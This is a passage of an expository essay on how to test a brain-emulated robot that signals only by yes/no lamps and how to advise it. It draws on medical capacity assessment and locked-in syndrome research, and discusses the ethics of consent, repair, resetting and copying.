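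Old memories and new ones need separate questions. The copy might know every pupil the teacher had in 1998 but forget each visitor within a minute, as some people with damage to the hippocampus do. To test new memories, a questioner can show it a picture of a lighthouse in the morning and ask two questions in the afternoon, one about whether the picture showed a lighthouse and one about whether it showed a windmill. Correct answers about both old and new memories show that the robot can store and retrieve information. They do not show that it remembers Hill Road School as the teacher did, as a place where she once stood, because a file can hold the same fact.

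Word questions can follow the Brief Evaluation of Receptive Aphasia, described by Aubinet and colleagues. The examiner says a word or sentence, and the patient looks at one of two pictures. Some pairs of words differ by a single sound, others belong to the same category, and some pairs of sentences differ only in grammar. The questioner can show the robot a picture of a girl pushing a boy and ask, "Is the boy being pushed?" and later, "Is the boy pushing?" If the robot knows the nouns but answers these questions wrongly, it has probably lost some grammar, and she can then keep her sentences simple.

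A robot that passes the word questions understands how English speakers use those words, at least well enough to choose between two answers. It may not connect the words with anything outside language, since a language model with no camera could also answer correctly whether pears grow on trees. Questions about pictures are a better test of that connection because the robot has to match the sentence with what it sees, but many current models can do this too.

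Questions about the situation should begin with the bedside items because their right answers, like the answer to the question about the cup on the table, change with what the robot can see. The questioner can then ask about the robot's own situation, such as whether it can move its arms, whether the person talking to it is on its left, and whether it lit the yes lamp for the previous question.

The robot may make mistakes about its body for innocent reasons. A mind copied from a woman with arms might feel that it still has them, as people can feel a limb after an amputation, and it may not know about the scan. The testers should first explain its circumstances and check whether it has understood them. They should leave out "Are you the teacher?", because philosophers disagree about the answer and the testers would only be marking the robot's opinion. Even a perfect score on this group of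 questions would not show that the robot is conscious, since a car that detects pedestrians and reports its own speed also has accurate information about its surroundings and itself.

Reasoning questions have to be new, so the questioner should write them on the day. The story about Anna's key is a standard test of whether children understand that others can hold false beliefs, and any language model will have been trained on hundreds of versions. She could invent a rule instead. "Visitors with a red badge leave by the back door, unless they are carrying something wet. Mr Osei has a red badge and a dry umbrella. Should he leave by the back door?" The other question in the pair is the same, except that the umbrella is dripping. She should use many different kinds of problem, since a short program could solve any one kind.

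The robot could still reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a single lamp would not reveal this. Follow-up questions can help. If the robot says that Mr Osei should use the back door, she can ask whether it would say the same if his badge were green, and whether the colour of the umbrella matters. (The rule doesn't cover green badges, so for the first question she needs either a lamp for "neither" or an extra rule about them.) Even if the robot reasons well about umbrellas, it may not reason well about its own future, where fear or hope might interfere.

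The scores have to be read with lamp errors in mind. If the lamps are right 90 percent of the time, a robot that knows every answer will score at least 16 out of 20 in all four groups only 84 percent of the time. One low score might therefore be bad luck, so she should repeat that group with new questions before concluding that the robot lacks an ability.

Suppose, however, that the robot scores 19 for memory, 18 for words, 17 for its situation and 9 for reasoning. The lamps cannot be the cause, because they worked in the other three groups and she mixed all 80 questions at random. A score of 9 is about 250,000 times more likely if the robot is guessing than if it is 90 percent accurate. The robot might still be forgetting the beginning of a long question before she reaches the end. She can check by telling it the story about Anna and asking only whether Anna put the key in the red drawer.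 If it gets simple questions like that right and still fails to work out where Anna will look, she can rely on it to tell her whether it taught at Hill Road School, but not to work out what follows from a rule it has just heard.

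## Whether it can be advised and its decisions accepted

A robot that cannot work out what follows from a new rule may still be able to tell an engineer that it wants the radio off. Doctors judge a patient's decision-making capacity separately for each decision, so they may let her choose her lunch and still doubt that she can weigh up an operation. The engineer likewise has to find out whether the robot can make the particular decision it faces. She has to advise it first, because it cannot choose well between options it knows nothing about.

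### What an adviser has to do

Unlike a questioner testing the robot's knowledge, an adviser does not already have the right answers, because they depend partly on what the robot cares about. She should begin by finding that out. *The Role of Life History Questionnaires in Defining Individualised Goals of Care* (2025), a pilot study on patients with cognitive motor dissociation, examines how questionnaires about patients' past lives could help set goals for their care. The robot's adviser could collect such a history from the teacher's friends. She would still have to check it with the robot, which may want different things after a year of signalling only with two lamps.

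Suppose the friends suggest five aims: keeping old memories, understanding speech, seeing former pupils, avoiding pain and being left in peace. The adviser can ask of any two whether the first matters more than the second. Five aims have 120 possible orders, so with perfect lamps seven well-chosen questions are enough to find the robot's order. Asking about all ten pairs takes longer but can expose contradictions, such as preferring memories to speech, speech to pupils and pupils to memories. If the lamps show the intended answer 90 percent of the time, all ten answers will be as intended only 35 percent of the time, so the adviser should repeat any questions whose answers conflict before concluding that the robot is confused.

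She then gives the information in short pieces and asks about each one before going on. Her wording can push the robot towards an answer. People often choose differently after hearing "nine chances in ten of keeping your memories" than after hearing "one chance in ten of losing them", though the two mean the same thing, so she should use both. If she badly wants the robot to agree, somebody else should give the advice, or at least sit in and argue against agreeing.

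The robot's objections are easy to miss because it cannot stretch out a second "no", as Chil could until his family realised that they were on the wrong track. The adviser should stop after each piece of information, ask, "Is something wrong with what I just said?" and leave time for an answer. She and the robot can also agree that a flashing "no" lamp means "stop", even while she is talking. If the robot's answers start to contradict each other, she should consider that it may be rejecting her whole line of questions, as Chil did when the nurse offered him butter.

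### Four abilities

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that courts and doctors look for in a patient who has to make a decision: understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about the options, and making a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives these four as the usual division of capacity. Some writers add a fifth, having values to judge the options by.

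Grisso and Appelbaum later built an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, around these four abilities. The doctor explains the illness and the treatment, and the patient repeats the explanation in her own words. The doctor gives up to six points for understanding, four for appreciation, eight for reasoning and two for expressing a choice. The interview has no overall pass mark, so the doctor has to judge what the scores mean for the decision at hand.

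| Ability | How well yes and no can test it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Well, with a reversed pair of questions about each fact | Whether the robot would recall the fact without a reminder |
| Appreciation | Badly, with questions such as "Could this happen to you?" | Whether it believes what it agrees to |
| Reasoning | Partly, by changing the facts to see whether its choice changes | Consequences that nobody has mentioned to it |
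| Choice | Well, if the lamps are reliable | Options that nobody has offered it |

Even patients who can talk may find it difficult to appreciate that medical facts apply to them. A woman may be able to recite the dangers of gangrene and still be sure that her own black foot is only dirty. Similarly, the robot might understand that a machine in the room has a failing part without believing that it is that machine. Asking about consequences works better than asking the robot to agree. The adviser can ask, "If the part fails tonight, will you be able to understand me tomorrow?"

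In the MacArthur interview, two of the eight points for reasoning are for everyday consequences that the patient thinks of herself, such as having nobody to feed the cat while she is in hospital. The robot cannot earn those points by answering yes or no to consequences the adviser suggests, because the adviser thought of them. It can earn them by spelling out its own, though the word "cat" alone would take 15 answers.

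Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person making a decision must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate the decision by any means. The notes that accompany the Act mention blinking an eye as one such means.

### When a patient cannot explain a choice

Doctors normally ask why a patient wants or refuses a treatment and judge the answer, but speech therapists often work with people who cannot explain their reasons. In Toronto, Alexandra Carling-Rowland and colleagues developed a communication aid for people with aphasia who have to decide whether to move into a nursing home. It presents the choice in pictures and short written sentences, and the examiner checks each answer before going on.

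In 2012 an English judge had to decide whether a man with motor neurone disease, known in court as XB, had validly refused in advance to stay on a ventilator. XB could communicate only with his eyes, and one of his carers doubted that he had agreed to the document recording the refusal. The judge heard from people who had been at the meeting where he apparently agreed to it, and upheld the refusal. A film of that meeting would have been better evidence than their memories, so the robot's engineer should film any meeting where the robot makes a similar decision.

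The philosopher Andrew Peterson and colleagues have proposed a way to assess decision-making capacity in patients who can answer only through a brain scanner. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* (2014) explains that they break down each ability in the MacArthur interview into the mental functions it depends on. Researchers would then measure those functions with standard psychological tests adapted for the scanner. The method is meant for patients who are covertly aware and have kept a high level of mental ability. Other ethicists had argued that neuroimaging could never establish capacity, and Peterson claims only that it could in principle. He acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity After Severe Brain Injury*, that "skepticism is rife".

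A weakness of the plan is that a patient might pass the test for every function but be unable to combine them, just as a learner with good eyesight, quick reflexes and a perfect score on road signs may be unable to drive. Fatigue is another obstacle. *Empowering the voiceless* (2022) warns that these patients tire so easily that even basic yes-no communication remains hard.

Some critics object that a person in such a state could hardly be psychologically healthy, or that the injury might have changed what she values. Both objections treat the patient's old self as the standard. If doctors accepted them, a patient who reasons well would lose the right to decide because her wishes had changed. Likewise, if the robot wants something different from what the copied teacher wanted before the scan, that is a reason to ask it more questions, but it does not prove that the robot cannot decide.

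The robot's adviser can use several substitutes for an explanation. She can read out a list of possible reasons, including a few that make no sense, and ask which ones matter to it. She can change one fact at a time and see whether its choice changes in a sensible direction. She can also ask it to spell a single word. If she asks what it is most afraid of losing and it spells PUPILS, she learns something that was not on her list. The word takes only 30 yes-or-no answers, or about five minutes at ten seconds each.

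### Pain and daily care

In February 2012 Adrian Owen's team scanned Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had considered vegetative since a car accident about twelve years earlier. According to *Beyond words* in Maclean's, he identified his own name, his support worker's name and the date by using one pattern of brain activity for yes and another for no. When the team asked whether he was in physical pain, he answered no. The BBC's *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'* called this the first time an uncommunicative patient with a severe brain injury had given an answer relevant to his care.

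Nobody could check the answer about pain, so how far it can be trusted depends on the answers that could be checked. Owen said his team had scanned Routley several times and that Routley was clearly choosing his answers. Bedside examinations after the scans still suggested that he was vegetative. According to Discover's *A scuffle in the coma ward*, a group of doctors complained in the *British Medical Journal* that the BBC programme about him had blurred the difference between vegetative and minimally conscious patients. Walsh, Simmonds and colleagues (2013) replied in *Panorama responds to editorial on fMRI for vegetative and minimally conscious states*, whose signatories included Owen and Bryan Young, Routley's neurologist.

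Even a doubtful answer about pain is useful, because the doctor can act on it cautiously. If a patient signals yes, the doctor can look for a cause, try a painkiller and ask again. If the yes was an error, the patient has probably had an unnecessary dose and a few hours of drowsiness. If the patient signals no, the doctor should ask again the next day and should not stop an existing treatment because of one answer.

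Even patients who communicate fairly well need to be asked about pain. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* collected answers from 51 people, 25 of whom were in pain, and most of those 25 said they did not tell the clinical staff. It is even harder for the robot to raise the subject, so its carers should ask regularly about pain and about smaller matters such as the radio, the temperature and visitors. Owen hoped to ask his patients when they would like to be washed and fed. Wrong answers about these smaller matters do little harm, and the robot gets practice in making choices and seeing people act on them.

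### How locked-in people rate their lives

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues asked patients about their own lives, which healthy people tend to assume must be unbearable. In January 2008 the team wrote to 168 members of the French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Patients rated their present lives from −5 (the worst period of their lives) to +5 (the best period before the illness). The scale has eleven steps, so the robot could give a rating with four yes-no answers.

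Of the 168 patients, 91 replied (54 percent), and the team could use the answers of 65 (39 percent). It classed 47 of them as happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 as unhappy, with a median of −4. On average, patients were happier if they had been locked in for longer, had recovered some speech or had no anxiety.

Newspapers reported that most locked-in patients are happy. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, called this false and pointed to how few patients had answered. The 47 happy patients are only 28 percent of those invited. Bruno and colleagues also counted a rating of 0 as happy, and by the breakdown the blog quotes, only 38 of the 47 gave their lives a positive rating. They acknowledge that the unhappiest patients may not have replied, and that those who left out the rating had more pain than the others. A relative or carer helped each patient with the form, and a patient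 may not want to tell his wife that he is miserable. The link between happiness and time spent locked in is ambiguous too, because unhappy patients may die sooner.

The survey is still good evidence against the assumption that nobody could want such a life. A follow-up by Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, also counts against it. They surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (2021) reports that quality of life had stayed the same or improved for nearly 75 percent. How severely disabled a patient was in 2007 did not predict quality of life in 2013. The comparison leaves out everyone who died between the two surveys.

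Bruno and colleagues also asked about death. Four of the 59 patients who answered (7 percent) wished for euthanasia, which was illegal in France. But 58 percent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Only about half of the happy patients wanted resuscitation, compared with 14 percent of the unhappy ones. An adviser therefore cannot tell from someone's happiness what they want done. A robot that rates its life at +3 may still refuse a repair that would prolong its life.

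### Whether to ask the gravest questions

Owen was willing to ask patients about pain and music but, according to CBS News, would not ask whether they wanted to end their lives. One reason to agree with him is that some decoders and helpers have attributed answers to patients that the patients did not give. Such a mistake does little harm when the question is about music, but a death can't be undone. A bare yes also doesn't show whether the patient means "always" or "tonight", or whether she would change her mind if someone moved her bed to the window.

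The other side holds that not raising the subject takes the decision away from the patient and gives it to somebody else. The law in many Western countries presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Doctors presume that vegetative and minimally conscious patients cannot, and turn to a substitute, usually a relative. *Empowering the voiceless* argues that this presumption is no longer self-evident now that some of these patients can answer questions, and looks to supported decision-making, in which others help the patient decide instead of deciding for her. The issue hardly arises for most patients, because only a handful of research institutions in the world could offer the necessary scans, according to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (2020).

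Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, reports that professional societies now recommend routine testing for cognitive motor dissociation to help plan patients' care. She argues that staff should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious, and that their suffering can go beyond physical pain. Young, Koch and Claassen (2025), in *An ethical framework to assess covert consciousness*, address the ethics of the testing. Presuming that a patient can suffer is a much smaller step than accepting her decision to refuse treatment, because it only commits staff to treating her kindly and giving her painkillers.

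Patients with a reliable way to answer can be asked grave questions and decide them. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 locked-in Polish patients about ventilators, feeding tubes and hastening death. Tony Nicklinson, an Englishman with locked-in syndrome, used a letter board and an eye-controlled computer to spell out his wish to die, and took his case to the High Court. In August 2012 the judges refused to let a doctor end his life because the law forbade it, not because they doubted that he could decide. He stopped eating and died six days after the ruling.

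People also disagree about when to accept a decision to die. Bruno and colleagues think that a newly locked-in patient who asks to die should wait until her well-being has settled, which may take a year, because she has a good chance of becoming happy again. They cite an earlier study in which four of seven long-term survivors had thought about suicide, but all seven wanted treatment to continue. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu objected to making depressed patients wait, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. A year is a long time for someone who finds each day intolerable, and the patients who became happy cannot consent to the wait for her.

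This dispute is partly about whether to ask a question and partly about whether to act on the answer, and the case for asking is stronger. An adviser can ask whether a patient wants to talk about stopping treatment without promising to stop it. She should first explain what would follow from each answer, because a patient who cannot ask "Why do you want to know?" may take the question for a suggestion. Acting on a yes requires much more. Nicklinson gave reasons in his own words for years, and a yes lamp provides almost none of that, however many times it lights.

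### How sure is sure enough

In the 1980s the American ethicist James Drane proposed that doctors should demand more of a patient as the decision becomes more dangerous. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed the idea in 1989, and *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* applies it to patients in scanners.

A little arithmetic makes the proposal exact. Let p be the probability that a signal expresses the robot's own informed choice. Let A be the harm of acting on the signal if it does not, and R the harm of ignoring it if it does. Acting is better on average when

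p > A / (A + R).

If someone asks the robot about the radio, acting on an answer that isn't a real choice is about as bad as ignoring one that is, so the engineer can accept any answer that is more than 50 percent likely to be a real choice. If acting wrongly would be 20 times as bad as ignoring a real choice, she needs more than 95 percent. If it would be 999 times as bad, as it might be when the question is whether to delete the robot for good, she needs more than 99.9 percent.

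The ethicist Mark Wicclair and other critics object that if refusing an operation is more dangerous than having it, a patient could be competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it, although she has to understand the same facts either way. A doctor who dislikes a refusal could then raise the standard until the patient fails. Wicclair's objection is weaker if the doctor requires better evidence of the same ability rather than more ability, but the doctor still chooses A and R. Anyone who sets A high enough can ignore any patient forever. To limit this, people with no interest in the outcome should set the threshold before anyone asks the question, and count the harm of doing nothing.

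Repeating a question can also raise p only up to a limit. Suppose the engineer is 96 percent sure that the robot understands its situation and can reason about it. Repetition can remove nearly all her doubt about the lamps, but p will stay at or below 96 percent. A p of 96 percent is just enough for the decision that needed 95 percent, but far too low for deletion. To raise p further, she needs better evidence that the robot understands, such as reasons it has spelled out itself.

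### A repair that may erase memories

Suppose a fault is spreading through the robot's memory hardware. Without repair, the robot has an even chance of losing its understanding of speech within a year. The repair would almost certainly stop the fault, but it has a one in ten chance of erasing everything the teacher remembered from before she was forty. Every saved copy contains the same fault, so nobody could restore what was lost.

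Before the first session, the engineer tests the lamps with simple commands and finds that they show the robot's intended answer 90 percent of the time. She writes down her questions. The robot's representative, whom the teacher chose before the scan, agrees on what will happen if the robot reaches no decision. An adviser from outside the company then takes the robot through seven steps, mixing in questions about private information to check that the robot is still the one answering.

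1. **Permission.** "Would you like to talk about the repair now?" If the robot confirms a no, she leaves and comes back another day.
2. **Facts.** After explaining each fact, she asks a reversed pair, such as "Could the repair erase memories?" and, later, "Is the repair certain to erase memories?" She explains again whatever the robot gets wrong.
3. **Its own case.** "If we do nothing, might you stop understanding me?" "Could you forget your own pupils?" "Do you believe what I have told you about the fault?"
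4. **Reasons.** She reads out considerations and asks whether each one matters. The list includes the colour of the replacement part.
5. **Changed facts.** "If the repair were certain to erase those memories, would you want it?" "If it could not erase anything, would you want it?"
6. **The choice.** She asks ten questions, mixed in with the others. In five of them yes means repair ("Do you want us to repair the fault?"), and in the other five no does ("Should we leave the fault alone?").
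7. **Anything missing.** "Is there another option you want us to consider?" If the robot signals yes, they start spelling.

The fifth step largely takes the place of an explanation. If the robot would refuse a repair that was certain to erase its memories and accept one that could not erase them, the adviser can find the highest risk it would accept by asking about risks in between. Suppose it would accept one chance in four but not one in two. Accepting a repair with a real risk of one in ten is consistent with that. If it accepts the repair but its answers put its limit at one in fifty, either it has misunderstood the risk or she got a wrong answer from the lamps, and she should go back to the facts.

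A second adviser, who does not know the result, repeats the session at least a week later with the meanings of the lamps reversed. If at least eight of the ten answers to the choice questions favor the same option on both days, the engineer accepts the decision. If the answers favor opposite options on the two days, she stops. If the result is unclear on one or both days, she allows one more session, and accepts a decision only if the answers favor the same option on two of the three days and the opposite option on none. After that she stops asking, because a robot that is asked often enough may give in.

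The pass mark can be higher when the stakes are higher. The table shows the results of this rule for a robot that has made up its mind and for one that wavers, with each answer equally likely to be yes or no.

| Pass mark each day | A decided robot gets its decision accepted | A wavering robot seems to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 99 percent of the time | once in 60 attempts |
| 9 of 10 | 83 percent of the time | once in 1,500 attempts |
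| 10 of 10 | 28 percent of the time | once in 175,000 attempts |

A pass mark of nine seems about right for this repair. A stricter mark of ten would ignore most robots that had made up their minds, and here the robot may lose its language if nothing is done. The last column is too optimistic because a wavering mind remembers what it signalled a minute ago and tends to stick to it, so ten answers from one afternoon may all reflect a single mood. The week between the sessions protects the robot better than the number of questions does.

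If the robot accepts the repair, the engineer should ask again on the morning of the repair and call it off if the robot objects. If the robot reaches no decision, she still faces a choice, because leaving the fault alone also risks harming its mind. The representative then decides, using the teacher's written wishes and whatever the robot has made clear about its aims.

### Pausing, resetting and copying the robot

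The engineer could also do things that no doctor can do with a patient. She could pause the robot for a month while experts study the fault, and it would not notice the gap. She could restore its saved state after the session and repeat the session with different wording. She could start twenty copies and advise each separately, or try the repair on a copy first.

*Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) points out that emulations run in isolation on identical inputs all behave identically. If twenty identical copies hear the same recording and light the yes lamp, the engineer therefore learns no more than she would from one copy. She learns more if each copy hears the facts in a different order from a different adviser. If 19 of the 20 then accept the repair, the decision does not depend much on who gave the advice or how. If only 11 accept it, the robot has no settled view, however firmly any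 one copy answers.

The same tools make the robot easy to manipulate. An engineer who wants a yes could reset the robot after every no and try new wording until the yes lamp lit, and the robot would remember only the last conversation. Anyone who uses resets should therefore choose all the wordings in advance and record every run.

The methods may also wrong the robot. A reset erases whatever it has thought and felt since its state was saved. The repair might do the same harm on a larger scale, so resetting the robot without its permission is a strange way to find out whether it would permit the repair. A pause erases nothing, but the robot's visitors keep aging, and it may have wanted that time with them.

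Copies raise a bigger problem, because somebody has to decide what happens to them afterwards. Kent asks whether running the same conscious life many times is worth many times as much as running it once, or only the same amount, and leaves the question open. Someone who thinks identical copies count only once might feel justified in deleting 19 of them. But the engineer gets useful evidence only from copies that have talked to different advisers, and those copies are no longer identical, so this argument doesn't justify deleting them.

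Trying the repair on a copy leads to the same difficulty. If the copy keeps the robot's memories, the engineer has a repaired robot and a faulty one that both remember being the teacher. She could keep the repaired one and delete the other, and the company would avoid the risk. But the faulty robot might see this as its own death, and it agreed at most to a repair.

Kent assumes for the sake of argument that emulations are conscious, and accepts that they would presumably have no moral weight if they were not. Nobody knows whether they would be conscious. Anders Sandberg argued in 2014 that researchers should treat an emulation as if it had the same mental properties as the original, which is close to what Hawkins recommends for silent patients. By that rule, the engineer should explain to the robot what would happen to any copies and ask its permission before she resets or copies it. Even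 a clear yes would not settle the matter, because every copy would remember giving permission but might still signal no when the time came to delete it.
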